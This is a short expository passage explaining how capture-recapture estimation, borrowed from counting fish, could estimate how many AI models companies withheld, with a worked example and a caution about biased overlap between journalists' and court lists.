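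Some decisions will stay hidden, but researchers may be able to estimate how many. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose journalists have found 12 withheld models and court documents mention 10, with 4 on both lists. If the lists are independent, there are about 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30 withheld models. But reporters and lawyers tend to find the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A model that an executive rejected in conversation, before anyone had written a plan for it, would also have almost no chance of appearing on either list.
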